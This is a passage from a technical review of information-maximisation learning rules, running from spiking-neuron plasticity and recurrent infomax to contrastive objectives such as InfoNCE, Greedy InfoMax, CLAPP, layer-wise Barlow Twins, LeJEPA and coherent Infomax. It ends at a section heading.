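Suppose a neuron with a given recent history fires in 1% of intervals on average, and the current input raises this to 5%. A spike then contributes log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, and silence contributes −0.06 bits. Silence immediately after a spike contributes nothing, because the neuron cannot fire then, whatever its input.

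### A threshold between weakening and strengthening

Toyoizumi, Pfister and colleagues (2005), in *Generalized Bienenstock–Cooper–Munro rule for spiking neurons that maximizes information transmission*, derived a rule that increases this information for a neuron with 100 excitatory synapses. A neuron can usually transmit more by firing faster, so they subtracted a penalty:

L = I − γD(P‖P̃).

P is the distribution of the neuron's spike trains, P̃ is the distribution for a neuron that fires steadily at a target rate, and γ sets the size of the penalty. This rule changes only the synapses, whereas Zhang and Li's spiking neurons approach their target by adjusting their membranes.

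The rule is easiest to derive without the pause after each spike. Let ν be the neuron's current firing rate, ν̄ its recent average and ν₀ the target. If earlier spikes reveal little about the current input, the information per second is the average of ν ln(ν/ν̄) nats. This is the measure that Treves and colleagues used for neurons in monkeys, multiplied by the average rate. The penalty per second is γ[ν̄ ln(ν̄/ν₀) − ν̄ + ν₀]. Raising ν slightly at one moment changes L in proportion to

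ln(ν/ν̄) − γ ln(ν̄/ν₀) = ln(ν/θ), with θ = ν̄(ν̄/ν₀)^γ.

An active synapse should therefore strengthen when the neuron fires faster than θ and weaken when it fires more slowly. If γ is 1 and the target is 20 spikes per second, θ is 5 for a neuron that has averaged 10 spikes per second and 45 for one that has averaged 30, so a neuron that has been too active weakens most of its active synapses.

Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro proposed a rule of this kind, the BCM rule, in 1982 to explain how neurons in the visual cortex develop their preferences. They assumed a sliding threshold, whereas here it follows from the objective. According to Toyoizumi and colleagues, experiments have since confirmed both the threshold and its movement.

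Without the penalty, the threshold θ equals the average rate, and nothing stops that rate from growing, because doubling every firing rate doubles the information per second. The penalty makes the threshold rise faster than the average rate, which keeps the neuron's activity under control.

The full rule, which includes the pause after each spike, multiplies two factors. The first measures how often input at the synapse has recently coincided with the neuron's spikes, compared with how often this would be expected. The second compares the neuron's current firing with its average, and that average with the target. Most of this information could be available at the synapse, because the neuron's spikes travel back into its dendrites, receptors detect incoming spikes, and the local voltage gives a rough estimate of the total input.

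In one simulation, 25 inputs switched together every second among rates of 2, 13, 25 and 40 spikes per second, while the other 75 stayed at 20. Both groups had the same average rate, but the synapses with varying input became strong. The number of output spikes in a second then identified the input pattern about 80% of the time. Some of the synapses with constant input also strengthened because the neuron needed them to reach the penalty's target rate, but they contributed little information.

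In another simulation, all 100 inputs fired at 20 spikes per second, but within one group of 50, any two inputs shared 10% of their spikes. Most synapses in that group strengthened. A rule based only on firing rates could not have distinguished that group from the other 50 inputs.

### Which features of spike-timing-dependent plasticity follow

In experiments, a synapse strengthens when its input arrives just before the neuron spikes and weakens when the input arrives just after. Both effects fade over a few tens of milliseconds as the gap between input and spike grows. Several attempts to derive this timing dependence from Infomax explain the strengthening better than the weakening.

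*Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity and Relevant Mutual Information Maximization* (Chechik, 2003) found that the time course of strengthening should depend on how the synapse transmits a spike and how quickly the membrane leaks charge. An earlier version of the work, *Temporally Dependent Plasticity* (Chechik and Tishby), explains that this is because an input affects the neuron's output only while it still affects the voltage. If the effect on the voltage decays with time constant τ, the strengthening curve is the sum of two exponentials, with time constants τ and τ/2. Neurons that leak more slowly should therefore have longer windows for strengthening, which experimenters could test.

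In Chechik's model, synaptic weakening removes the influence of common background activity, and the best weakening curve is flat over time. The measured curve fades. Chechik suggests that a cell's tendency to forget past events could change the curve's shape, but the model does not specify how. In the earlier version, an external signal triggers learning when a rare pattern is present, whereas in experiments the neuron's own spike triggers it. Chechik and Tishby suggest that the spike could replace the signal if attention made the neuron more excitable during rare patterns.

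*Spike-timing Dependent Plasticity and Mutual Information Maximization for a Spiking Neuron Model* (Toyoizumi, Pfister and colleagues, 2004) derives both halves of the curve by assuming that the input fluctuates only slightly. The strengthening half follows the shape of the voltage response to an input spike, and the weakening half comes from the neuron's reduced ability to fire after it spikes.

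Yoshida and Toyoizumi (2022), in *Information maximization explains state-dependent synaptic plasticity and memory reorganization*, replaced the penalty on firing rate with a cost for strong synapses, so that each input spike slightly weakens its synapse. An input that arrives just after the neuron has fired adds little information, and the cost then dominates. In this model, the strengthening caused by an input that arrives before the spike is roughly proportional to

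ln(1 + Δg/ḡ)/(ḡ + Δg),

where ḡ is the average firing rate and Δg is the increase that the input causes.

During deep sleep, cortical neurons alternate between active "up" states and quiet "down" states. Yoshida and Toyoizumi's simulated neuron averaged about 5.9 spikes per second in the up state and 0.5 in the down state. If an input adds 5 spikes per second in either state, the formula gives nearly eight times as much strengthening in the down state. The model therefore reproduces an experiment in anaesthetised mice, where plasticity shifted towards weakening in up states. Yoshida and Toyoizumi chose the synaptic cost to match one result from the down state, so the shift between states is the better test of the model. With weaker synapses and more inputs stimulated together, input alone could cause strengthening in both states.

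Even a perfect match to the timing curve would not show that synapses maximise information, because *Reducing Spike Train Variability* (Bohte and Mozer, 2004) derives the curve by making a neuron's response to a given input less variable. This lowers the noise entropy H(Y|X) without requiring a high output entropy H(Y). Some spiking rules leave out short-term timing. *A Biologically Plausible Learning Rule for Perceptual Systems of organisms* (2021) obtains a local Infomax rule by assuming that spikes are independent and that the order of stimuli within a short interval conveys little or no information.

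### Information that a network keeps about its own past

Rules for whole networks usually need a signal that single-neuron rules do not. In *Plasticity rules for learning sequential inputs under energetic constraints*, Grytskyy and Jolivet (2019) derived a network rule by maximising information minus energy use. The rule has a sliding threshold like the BCM rule's, but it also needs one variable shared by all synapses.

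Tanaka, Kaneko and Aoyagi (2008), in *Recurrent infomax generates cell assemblies, avalanches, and simple cell-like selectivity*, changed the objective as well. Their method, recurrent Infomax, maximises the mutual information between a network's state x_t and its next state:

I(x_t; x_{t+1}) = H(x_{t+1}) − H(x_{t+1}|x_t).

The network should therefore produce many different firing patterns, each predictable from the last. Even without external input, a network that cycled endlessly through eight patterns would have 3 bits of mutual information between successive states, because all eight are equally common and each determines the next.

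In the model, each neuron either fires or stays silent at each step. Its firing probability never exceeds p_max, however strong its input, and its threshold adjusts to keep its average firing rate fixed. Tanaka and colleagues tested how the network learned under different conditions.

With p_max at 0.95 and patches from a photograph of a pine tree as input, the input neurons formed strong connections to 144 output neurons. The output neurons developed edge filters like those that independent component analysis and sparse coding produce, so this result does not favour recurrent Infomax over either method.

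Without outside input, the network began to repeat sequences of firing patterns. Tanaka and colleagues compare these to Hebb's cell assemblies, groups of neurons that repeatedly fire together. Repeated sequences help retain information because each pattern predicts the next. In another test, the researchers stimulated three neurons in a fixed order during learning. Afterwards, stimulating only the first made the other two fire with the same delays, of two and six steps.

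With p_max at 0.5, exact repeats were rare and activity came in bursts. The probability of a burst containing s spikes was roughly proportional to s^(−1.5). Beggs and Plenz had found the same relation in cultured slices of cortex, and called the bursts neuronal avalanches. Most neurons had two strong outgoing connections, each of which triggered a spike about half the time, so one spike led to one more on average. This balance is a critical point, where activity on average neither grows nor dies away. Any process in which each event triggers one more on average gives the same exponent, so the match with the cortical slices is better evidence for this balance than for Infomax. With p_max at 0.95, burst sizes no longer followed a power law.

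Iwade, Nakajima and colleagues (2018), in *Use of recurrent infomax to improve the memory capability*, tested how much such networks remember of their past inputs. They fed in random zeros and ones and trained a linear readout to recover earlier inputs from the network's current state. Memory improved over the first 1,000 weight updates and then declined, while the mutual information kept rising until about the 1,500th. By then, connections within the network were much stronger than those from the input, and the network was mostly preserving its own activity.

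Iwade and colleagues prevented the decline by making the input connections learn faster. Memory was best when those connections learned about seven times as fast, but at 30 times, the network retained mostly the latest input. Large speed-ups also lowered the final mutual information, so the networks that best remembered their input did not retain the most information about their own past.

### A local version and the signals it needs

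Tanaka and colleagues' rule is far from local, because each weight update requires inverses of covariance matrices for the whole network. In *A biologically plausible learning rule for the Infomax on recurrent neural networks*, Hayakawa, Kaneko and Aoyagi (2014) instead measured how well the network's previous state predicts each neuron separately, and added the logarithms of the results. This sum doesn't account for information the neurons share, so the objective also penalises correlated firing. Two more penalties keep each neuron near its target rate and limit swings in its total input.

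Each synapse keeps a short-lived record of its recent activity. The record rises if the neuron fires just after an input spike and falls if the neuron doesn't. The synapse then changes mainly in proportion to this record multiplied by a global signal, much as a reward signal controls learning in some other models. The global signal has four parts, one for predictability and one for each penalty. Three are sums of quantities that neurons could compute internally, so a fast-diffusing substance such as nitric oxide might carry them together. The fourth, for correlated firing, depends on the square of the network's total activity, and Hayakawa and colleagues suggest inhibitory neurons could supply it.

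With these signals, the rule reproduced the repeated sequences, avalanches, replay and edge filters. Hayakawa and colleagues also took one trained network of 50 neurons and shuffled its weights 100 times. The original network had more repeated sequences than any of the shuffled ones and, by their estimate, more information. The result therefore depends on how the weights are arranged among the connections.

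The rule matches only part of spike-timing-dependent plasticity. When the global signal is positive, an input spike just before the neuron's spike strengthens the synapse, as in experiments. But the rule weakens the synapse when the neuron fails to fire after an input, whereas in experiments the synapse weakens when the neuron fires before one. A model neuron can also excite some neurons and inhibit others, which real neurons generally do not do. Learning may also be slow. One stability test ran for two billion steps, or 23 days at one millisecond per step.

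The derivation assumes that the network settles into a single long-run distribution of states, which changes smoothly with the weights. Random firing guarantees a single distribution in principle, but a network with several persistent patterns of activity could take a very long time to move between them. Averages over a limited period would then describe only the pattern the network was in. This makes the rule a poor fit for associative memories, which store items as stable patterns. A rule that maximises redundancy can train these memories. The synaptic record also lasts only 5 to 20 steps in the simulations, so the rule largely misses a synapse's later effects.

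Without the penalty on input swings, the weights grew until the network fired almost periodically. Negative correlations then cancelled positive ones in the penalty for correlated firing, so that penalty no longer kept the neurons independent.

### What fast and slow plasticity can do

Barzon, Busiello and Nicoletti (2025), in *Plasticity-induced multistability on fast and slow timescales enables optimal information encoding*, studied how the speed of plasticity affects the information that a network carries about outside input. Their model has one excitatory and one inhibitory population, with activities x_E and x_I. Plasticity multiplies the strength of all the connections by e^s, where

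τ_p ds/dt = −s + p x_E x_I.

The rule is Hebbian if p is positive and anti-Hebbian if p is negative. Here, Hebbian change strengthens excitation and inhibition together.

If plasticity is much slower than changes in the input, s settles at a value that depends on the average activity. When inhibition is stronger than excitation, one coupling strength gives the most information about the input. If the input reaches only the excitatory population, Hebbian plasticity is best for networks whose coupling starts below this strength, and anti-Hebbian plasticity is best for those that start above it. Sending part of the input to the inhibitory population can reverse which rule is best, but making the input stronger does not. In some weakly coupled networks, the best strength is unstable, so plasticity cannot hold the network there.

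Plasticity that is faster than changes in the input, but slower than neural activity, adjusts the coupling to each input in turn. For some inputs the coupling has two stable values, and the previous input determines which one it reaches. Presenting the same three inputs in a different order can therefore produce different activity, which carries information about the order. In the simulations, this information was zero unless the coupling had two stable values for at least one input. The speed of plasticity therefore determines whether it tunes the network to its usual inputs or helps to distinguish sequences. Whether slow plasticity should be Hebbian depends on the coupling, the inhibition and the route of the input.

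The equations are linear in neural activity, so the analysis applies only when that activity returns to a steady level after a disturbance, which excludes networks that sustain their own activity. The analysis also assumes that activity settles before the input changes. When excitation is stronger than inhibition, the information is greatest at the point where the network becomes unstable, so the network cannot stably reach the optimum the model predicts.

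### Adaptive thresholds near the critical point

Networks may not need finely tuned connections to transmit information well. In *Optimal rate-variance coding due to firing threshold adaptation near criticality*, Girardi-Schappo, Maler and Longtin (2025) simulated 100,000 excitatory neurons, all connected to one another. With fixed thresholds, the mutual information between the input rate and the network's firing rate peaked at the critical coupling strength. They then made each spike raise the neuron's threshold by 10%, which then gradually recovered. The information stayed high across the coupling strengths they tested, because stronger coupling caused more firing, which raised the thresholds. A recovery time of about 1,100 milliseconds was best, slightly longer than the 100 to 1,000 milliseconds measured in some hippocampal neurons.

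A disadvantage of adaptation is that it narrows the range of inputs that a given range of firing rates can cover. At the critical point with fixed thresholds, firing rises with the square root of the input, so a tenfold range of firing rates covers a hundredfold range of inputs. With adaptive thresholds, firing rises in proportion to the input, so the same range of rates covers only a tenfold range of inputs.

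Very weak inputs hardly change the adaptive network's average firing rate, but they do change how much the rate fluctuates, and these fluctuations could indicate the input's strength. Girardi-Schappo and colleagues also measure "pattern coding" by the entropy of the network's firing rate at a fixed input. Infomax subtracts this entropy, H(Y|X), as noise, so the mutual information is better evidence for their conclusion.

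The model has no inhibition, and its results describe firing after the network has settled under a constant input rate. If thresholds take about a second to recover, the network would not have time to settle when a stimulus changes several times a second.

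## Training deep networks layer by layer with information objectives

Infomax seems well suited to deep networks because each layer could maximise the information it carries about the layer below without any error signal from above, but that information is hard to measure. Linsker's formula assumes Gaussian signals, and Bell and Sejnowski's rule needs an invertible layer with as many outputs as inputs. A typical layer of a deep network meets neither condition. In an invertible, noiseless layer with continuous inputs, the information is infinite whatever the weights are.

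The number of examples limits how much information an estimate can guarantee. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered methods that compute a lower bound from N samples and are right 99% of the time for every possible distribution. They proved that at least 96% of the time, such a bound will be no higher than 2 ln N + 5 nats, or about 47 bits for a million images. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take roughly 90 trillion images.

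Large collections of images hardly ever contain the same image twice. If N samples include no repeats, they could come from a distribution over a few times N² images or from one over vastly more, and there is no way to tell which from the samples alone. A cautious estimate of the entropy therefore cannot go much above the logarithm of N². The same limit applies to mutual information, which is never greater than entropy. Stronger assumptions about the distribution, such as Linsker's Gaussian assumption, can avoid the limit, but the estimate is then only as good as the assumption.

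### Agreement between two views

In *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms* (1992), Becker and Hinton changed what the network should be informative about. They gave small modules different parts of the same input and trained them to produce outputs that agreed. The inputs were pairs of dot patterns, one for each eye, in which only small shifts between matching dots revealed the depth of a surface. Neighbouring patches contained different dots but had similar depths, so the modules could agree only by extracting depth.

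Minimising the squared difference between the two outputs, a and b, does not work, because both modules can produce the same constant. In a later paper, Becker and Hinton, in *Learning to Make Coherent Predictions in Domains with Discontinuities*, explain that the difference has to be small relative to how much the outputs vary. Their measure compares two variances:

I = ½ log₂[V(a + b)/V(a − b)].

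If a and b each consist of the same Gaussian signal plus independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, I is the information that their average carries about the signal. With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, I is 2.2 bits.

Becker and Hinton then added units that predicted the depth at one patch from the depths at the two patches on each side. Trained on smoothly curved surfaces without depth labels or an interpolation rule, these units learned the weights −0.147, 0.675, 0.656 and −0.131. The ideal weights for noiseless depths are −0.167, 0.667, 0.667 and −0.167.

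Unlike Linsker's networks, these modules discard whatever the two patches do not share. The new objective is still related to Infomax. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* that, by the data-processing inequality, the information between the two outputs cannot exceed the information that both outputs together carry about the whole input. Maximising the new objective therefore raises a lower bound on the information the outputs carry about the input, and it is easier to estimate because the outputs usually have far fewer dimensions than the image.

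Later methods used different pairs of views. Deep InfoMax, which Hjelm and colleagues introduced, maximises the information between features of a whole image and features of its patches, taken from different layers of the same network. Other methods pair an image's colour channels or successive moments of a recording.

### InfoNCE and its ceiling

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, used successive moments. In their method, contrastive predictive coding (CPC), an encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a vector z, and a recurrent network summarises the vectors so far in a context c. The networks then have to pick out the true future vector from a set of N, where the other N − 1 come from elsewhere in the data. Each candidate gets a score

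f(z, c) = exp(zᵀWc),

where W is a learned matrix, with a separate one for each distance into the future. The loss, called InfoNCE, is

L = −⟨log [f(z_true, c) / Σ_j f(z_j, c)]⟩,

and it gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

I ≥ log N − L.

The bound follows from the ratio r of a candidate's probability in this context to its overall probability. The average of log r over true pairs is the mutual information. The best possible guess gives each candidate a probability proportional to its r. Since r averages 1 for a randomly chosen candidate, the r values of the N − 1 wrong candidates sum to about N − 1, and the true one gets a probability of about r/(r + N − 1). When r is much smaller than N, the loss is close to log N − log r, and the bound is close to the true information.

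When r is much larger than N, the guess is almost always right and the loss is almost zero. The bound is then close to its maximum, log N, however much information the pair shares. For example, if the context and the future share only a category, one of 1,024 equally common ones, they share 10 bits. The bound can reach only 3.99 bits with 16 candidates and about 9.2 bits with 1,024.

The original derivation relied on an approximation. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) gave the first exact proof in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*. They also compared InfoNCE with estimators that are not capped at log N. When the information is large, those estimators vary greatly from batch to batch, while InfoNCE is stable but underestimates it. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that natural images probably share more information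 than log N, so the bound is usually loose for them.

The features were still useful. Van den Oord and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted a linear classifier to recognise which of 41 speech sounds was spoken. It was right 64.6% of the time, compared with 74.6% for a network trained entirely on the labels. Adding one hidden layer to the classifier raised its accuracy to 72.5%. Much of the missing information was therefore present in the features, but not in a form that a linear classifier could use.

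### Greedy InfoMax: one loss per block

CPC trains all its layers together by backpropagation. In *Putting An End to End-to-End*, Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019) introduced Greedy InfoMax, which divides the network into blocks and gives each its own InfoNCE loss. Signals travel forward through the blocks, but no gradients pass between them. Each block learns to produce outputs that help predict its own outputs a few steps later. They show that this also raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the block's current output and its future input, which brings the objective close to Linsker's idea of preserving information at every stage.

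The image experiments used STL-10, which has many more unlabelled than labelled pictures. Each image was cut into a 7 × 7 grid of overlapping patches, and the rows were treated as successive moments. A 50-layer network, divided into three blocks, learned to predict lower patches from those above. A linear classifier on the final features reached 81.9% accuracy, against 80.5% for CPC with end-to-end training. This difference is well within the standard deviation of 3.1 points across CPC's runs. Deep InfoMax had reached 78.2% with a different network and a more flexible classifier.

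Training with labels reached only 71.4% accuracy end to end and 65.2% block by block, probably because there were too few labels. On speech, Greedy InfoMax recognised 62.5% of the sounds and CPC 64.9%. When Löwe and colleagues stopped gradients from travelling back through time in the final recurrent block, Greedy InfoMax's accuracy fell to 55.5%.

Training the blocks separately saves memory. Training only the first block took 2.5 gigabytes, compared with 7.0 for all three at once, but finishing each block before starting the next lowered accuracy on images to 79.8%.

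With 16 wrong candidates per comparison, the bound for each prediction stops at about 4 bits, so a block gains nothing from sharing more information than that with a future patch. The loss therefore doesn't support Löwe and colleagues' description of each block as maximally preserving the information in its inputs. Each block also contained many layers, and backpropagation still ran through all of them. *LoCo* (2020) reports that applying Greedy InfoMax to SimCLR, a stronger contrastive method, significantly lowered performance on the larger ImageNet collection. Its remedy is to overlap neighbouring blocks so that some gradient information passes between them.

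### From one layer to one synapse

The next step is to make each block a single layer. No error signal then crosses between layers, so the method is local to a layer, but not to a synapse. Illing, Ventura and colleagues (2020) explain in *Local plasticity rules can learn deep representations using self-supervised contrastive predictions* that the gradient of InfoNCE depends on all the candidates at once. A layer would have to replay its exact responses to the wrong candidates, and its neurons would have to send each other signals other than their activity.

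The CLAPP rule replaces the choice among many candidates with a yes-or-no question. An animal's next view should resemble the last one while it fixates on an object, but not after a rapid eye movement, or saccade, to a different object. Each layer learns to tell these two situations apart.

Let y_i be the current activity of unit i, and let p_i be a prediction of it that arrives in the unit's dendrites from the layer's previous activity:

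p_i = Σ_k v_ik y_k(previous).

The layer's score is s = Σ_i p_i y_i. It should be above 1 during a fixation and below −1 after a saccade. If it already is, nothing changes. Otherwise each feedforward weight changes by

Δw_ij ∝ m p_i g′(u_i) x_j,

where x_j is the input, u_i is the unit's summed input, g′ is the slope of its response, and the broadcast signal m is +1 during a fixation and −1 after a saccade. The prediction weights follow a simpler rule:

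Δv_ik ∝ m y_i y_k(previous).

The rule is Hebbian during a fixation and anti-Hebbian after a saccade. A score of 0.3 during a fixation means the prediction is too weak, so the rule strengthens it. After a saccade, the rule weakens a prediction with the same score. A second term in the feedforward rule does the same for the units that make the predictions, using a separate set of connections so that no synapse has to carry signals backwards.

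The rule extends the definition of locality a little. The prediction p_i comes from other units, but it reaches the neuron through ordinary synapses and needs to affect only the neuron's plasticity, not its activity. The broadcast signal is harder to supply, because it depends on whether the score, a sum over the whole layer, has passed its threshold. Isomura and Toyoizumi's error-gated rule needs a similar sum. Illing and colleagues suggest that each neuron could send its contribution in bursts of spikes to a neuron that adds up the contributions.

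They compared the methods on STL-10 with a network of six layers:

| Training | Where gradients travel | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CPC | Through all layers | 81.1 |
| CLAPP's loss, end to end | Through all layers | 80.3 |
| CLAPP's loss, two blocks of three layers | Within each block | 77.6 |
| CLAPP's loss, three blocks of two layers | Within each block | 77.4 |
| Greedy InfoMax, single-layer blocks | Within each layer | 75.6 |
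| CLAPP's loss, single layers, many comparisons at once | Within each layer | 75.0 |
| CLAPP, one input at a time | None needed | 73.6 |
| Labels, end to end | Through all layers | 73.2 |
| Labels, one layer at a time | Within each layer and its classifier | 66.3 |
| No training | None | 21.8 |

Training each layer separately causes most of the drop in accuracy, about 5 points with either loss function. Making the rule local to a synapse lowers accuracy by only another point or two. Löwe and colleagues' finding that training blocks in isolation doesn't reduce accuracy therefore seems to depend on having large blocks.

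CLAPP's accuracy rose with each layer up to the fifth, and units in later layers responded to things like wheels and patches of grass. Stacked layers trained with older Hebbian rules have generally failed to develop increasingly complex features. The version of CLAPP that makes many comparisons at once reached 61.7% on speech sounds, against 64.3% for CPC, and 41.6% on recognising actions in videos, against 35.7% for CPC. Illing and colleagues did not run the fully local version on video because it would have taken too long. Their networks were also convolutional, so units at different positions in the image shared the same weights. Real synapses have no obvious way to share weights, and they did not address this problem in the paper.

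### Wider layers

Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, asked whether wider layers could make up for the lack of gradients from later layers. A layer that learns alone may discard information that later layers need, and a wide layer can keep more.

They used the Barlow Twins loss, named after Barlow's redundancy hypothesis. It takes two randomly altered versions of each image, for instance with different crops and colours, and computes the correlation C_ij between feature i of one version and feature j of the other:

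L = Σ_i (1 − C_ii)² + λ Σ_{i≠j} C_ij².

The first term makes each feature agree across the two versions, and the second removes redundancy between features. They trained networks of four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They trained the layers either end to end or one at a time, freezing each layer before adding the next. To classify a test image, they took a vote among the 200 training images with the most similar features.

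| Units per position in the last layer | End to end (%) | Layer by layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 67.7 | 63.6 |
| 1,024 | 75.9 | 72.0 |
| 2,048 | 77.3 | 75.4 |
| 4,096 | 77.8 | 77.0 |
| 8,192 | 75.4 | 78.3 |

In the widest network, layer-wise training outperformed end-to-end training, even though Mansur and Zylberberg had chosen the training settings to suit end-to-end learning. This was partly because end-to-end performance declined late in training. With a learning rate that fell over time, the end-to-end network reached 77.1%. In eight-layer networks, and in four-layer networks with the SimCLR loss, the gap shrank, but the best end-to-end results remained slightly better.

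As of 2026, layer-local training can match backpropagation in shallow, very wide networks on small images. This improves on the 5-point shortfall in Illing and colleagues' experiment, though the networks and tasks differ. But it requires much larger networks, since making every layer 32 times wider multiplies the number of weights in most of the network by about a thousand. The method is also local only at the level of a layer, because each layer learns by backpropagation through a small temporary network on top of it, and the layer's loss function depends on correlations over a whole batch of images.

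In the widest four-layer network, end-to-end training reached a lower loss than layer-wise training but produced worse features, so the loss is only a rough measure of how useful the features are.

### Why the methods work

Tschannen and colleagues had found a similar mismatch for mutual information itself. They split images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves and trained an encoder on each half to maximise the estimated mutual information between the two encoders' outputs. They then fitted a linear classifier to the features of the top half. A linear classifier on the raw pixels of the top half classifies about 85% of the digits correctly.

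In one experiment, Tschannen and colleagues used encoders that are invertible whatever their weights. These encoders lose no information, so the true mutual information between the two halves of the image stayed constant throughout training. Yet the InfoNCE estimate and the classifier's accuracy both rose. The researchers then trained another encoder of this kind to make classification as hard as possible. Its features also kept all the information in the image, but they were much worse for classification than raw pixels. Similarly, a compressed image file can preserve the picture exactly but would be hopeless as input to a linear classifier.

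They also varied the function that scores pairs. A flexible scoring network can get closer to the true information than a simple product such as zᵀWc. With one of the estimators that has no ceiling, the most flexible scorer gave the tightest bound but features barely better than raw pixels, while the simple product gave the loosest bound and the best features. In a further test, they trained two kinds of encoder until both had the same estimated information. The convolutional encoder gave clearly better features, even though the two were equally good when trained with labels.

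These results make sense if the simple scorer is doing useful work. It can recognise a matching pair only if the encoders place related inputs in similar directions, which is also what a linear classifier needs. A flexible scorer can find the match in a tangled code, so the encoders have no reason to untangle it. Tschannen and colleagues connect this to metric learning, which trains networks to put similar items close together and different ones far apart. InfoNCE can be rewritten as

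log N − ⟨log(1 + Σ_wrong exp(s_wrong − s_true))⟩,

where s is the logarithm of the score f. For a simple product, this matches a loss that metric learning already used.

InfoNCE is guaranteed to be a lower bound on mutual information only if the wrong candidates are independent samples. Van den Oord and colleagues drew them from the same speaker, which breaks the guarantee but stops the network from using the voice to find the match. This slightly improved recognition of speech sounds, from 64.6% to 65.5%.

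A defender of Infomax could reply that Linsker always maximised information subject to constraints, and that the scorer and the architecture are constraints. Löwe and colleagues make the related argument that predicting a later input provides the regularisation a block needs. The reply is fair, but it means that the constraints, rather than information maximisation, explain most of what the network learns. If every invertible encoder is equally informative, the constraints decide which one the network learns, just as the response curve decided which filters Bell and Sejnowski's network learned from natural images.

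Illing and colleagues' comparison also supports Tschannen's account. Accuracy fell by less than a point when they replaced InfoNCE with a yes-or-no loss that is not a bound on information. Features must still share some information between views, or they cannot represent what the views have in common. The digit experiments are small, and they show that maximising information is not enough to get good features, but they don't show that it is irrelevant.

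### Covariances between layers, and a Gaussian target

An information objective can use only covariances, as Linsker's did, which avoids estimating the full distribution. *Correlative Information Maximization* (Bozkurt, Pehlevan and Erdogan, 2023) applies this approach to deep networks that learn from labels. Its objective is a covariance-based version of the mutual information between neighbouring layers. Because mutual information is symmetric, the objective can be written in terms of how well the lower layer predicts the upper one, or how well the upper layer predicts the lower. The first form gives the network its forward weights, and the second gives it a separate set of backward weights. The two sets do not have to match, which removes the weight transport problem. Unlike Greedy InfoMax and CLAPP, the method lets information about the correct answer reach the lower layers. Objectives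 for single neurons can also do this if each neuron receives a signal about what is relevant.

*LeJEPA* (2025) updates every layer together rather than locally, using gradients of a loss with two terms. *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs* (2026) describes the training step. The network encodes several views of each image, and the first term, a prediction loss, penalises the squared distance between each view's features and the average features of the larger views. The second term, SIGReg, pushes the features towards an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same spread in every direction.

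Constant features would minimise the prediction loss, which is the weakness that Becker and Hinton found in 1992. SIGReg rules out such features because their distribution is far from Gaussian. The two terms also resemble the two parts of mutual information. SIGReg keeps output entropy high, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy for its variance. The variation between views of the same image acts as noise, and the prediction loss reduces it.

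*LeJEPA* presents the isotropic Gaussian as the optimal distribution for features. Das and Chaudhari (2026) dispute this in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*. They show that the trained features do not reach this target, partly because SIGReg is too weak to enforce it. The prediction loss also pushes features away from it by making a vector's length depend on its direction, whereas the two are independent in an isotropic Gaussian.

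A stronger version of SIGReg helped slightly, reaching the same accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet in 1.3 times fewer passes through the data. Das and Chaudhari got a much larger improvement by loosening the target. They kept the Gaussian's distributions of length and direction but no longer required the two to be independent. On the full ImageNet, the looser target matched LeJEPA's accuracy in 4.7 times fewer passes and ended 1.8 points higher. Without the independence requirement, features can have lower entropy than the Gaussian, so the best target for learning was not the one with the most entropy.

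## Rules that select which information to keep

Plain Infomax does not distinguish useful information from useless information. The contrastive methods of the previous section address this by comparing views of the same thing. A neuron can also receive a second input that indicates what is relevant, such as a label, feedback from a later layer or the activity of its neighbours. Its learning rule can then favour information that the two inputs share.

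### Passing on what the context confirms

Kay and Phillips (2011), in *Coherent Infomax as a Computational Goal for Neural Systems*, give each unit two kinds of input. Driving inputs determine what the output is about, and contextual inputs from elsewhere in the network adjust it. If F is the driving (feedforward) input, C the context and Y the output, the unit should maximise the information that all three have in common:

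I(Y;F;C) = I(Y;F) − I(Y;F|C).

The last term is the information the output still gives about F once C is known. Suppose F consists of two independent fair bits, and the context C also contains the first bit. A unit that copies the first bit scores 1, and one that copies the second scores 0. Linsker's objective, I(Y;F), is 1 bit in both cases.

Kay and Phillips treat this as one member of a family of goals:

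G = I(Y;F;C) + φ₁I(Y;F|C) + φ₂I(Y;C|F) + φ₃H(Y|F,C).

Setting φ₁ to 1 and the other weights to 0 gives Linsker's objective. Setting only φ₂ to 1 gives I(Y;C), which is close to Becker and Hinton's objective if the context comes from a neighbouring module. A small positive φ₁ lets the unit keep some information that its context does not confirm but that might be useful elsewhere in the network.

Becker and Hinton used the second input only for learning. In coherent Infomax it also affects the unit's response, but it must not take over. If r is the weighted sum of the driving inputs and c that of the contextual ones, the unit fires with probability 1/(1 + e^(−A)), where

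A = ½r[1 + e^(2rc)].

With r at 1 and no context, the firing probability is 0.73. A context of 0.5 raises it to 0.87, and a context of −0.5 lowers it to 0.66. Context cannot reverse the sign of A, and it has no effect when r is zero. Kay and Phillips based this curve on NMDA receptors, channels whose current depends on the cell's voltage. They also suggest that driving inputs arrive near the cell body of a cortical pyramidal cell and contextual inputs arrive on its distant branches.

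The learning rule compares the unit's current firing probability with its averages for the same driving input and for the same context. In the original version, a unit had to store an average for every input pattern, which means over a million averages for 20 binary inputs. Kay and Phillips reduced the storage by averaging over values of the sums r and c instead, so it no longer grows with the number of inputs.

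The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced, also penalises whatever irrelevant information the output keeps. It minimises

I(X;Y) − βI(Y;C),

where X is the whole input, C is now the relevant variable, such as a category, and β sets the value of a relevant bit. In the two-bit example, an output that keeps both bits scores 2 − β, one that keeps only the relevant bit scores 1 − β, and one that keeps nothing scores 0. If β is greater than 1, it is best to keep only the relevant bit. Coherent Infomax with φ₁ at 0 gives the same score to an output that keeps both bits as to one that keeps only the first, so it drops the second bit only when the unit has no room for it.

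### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

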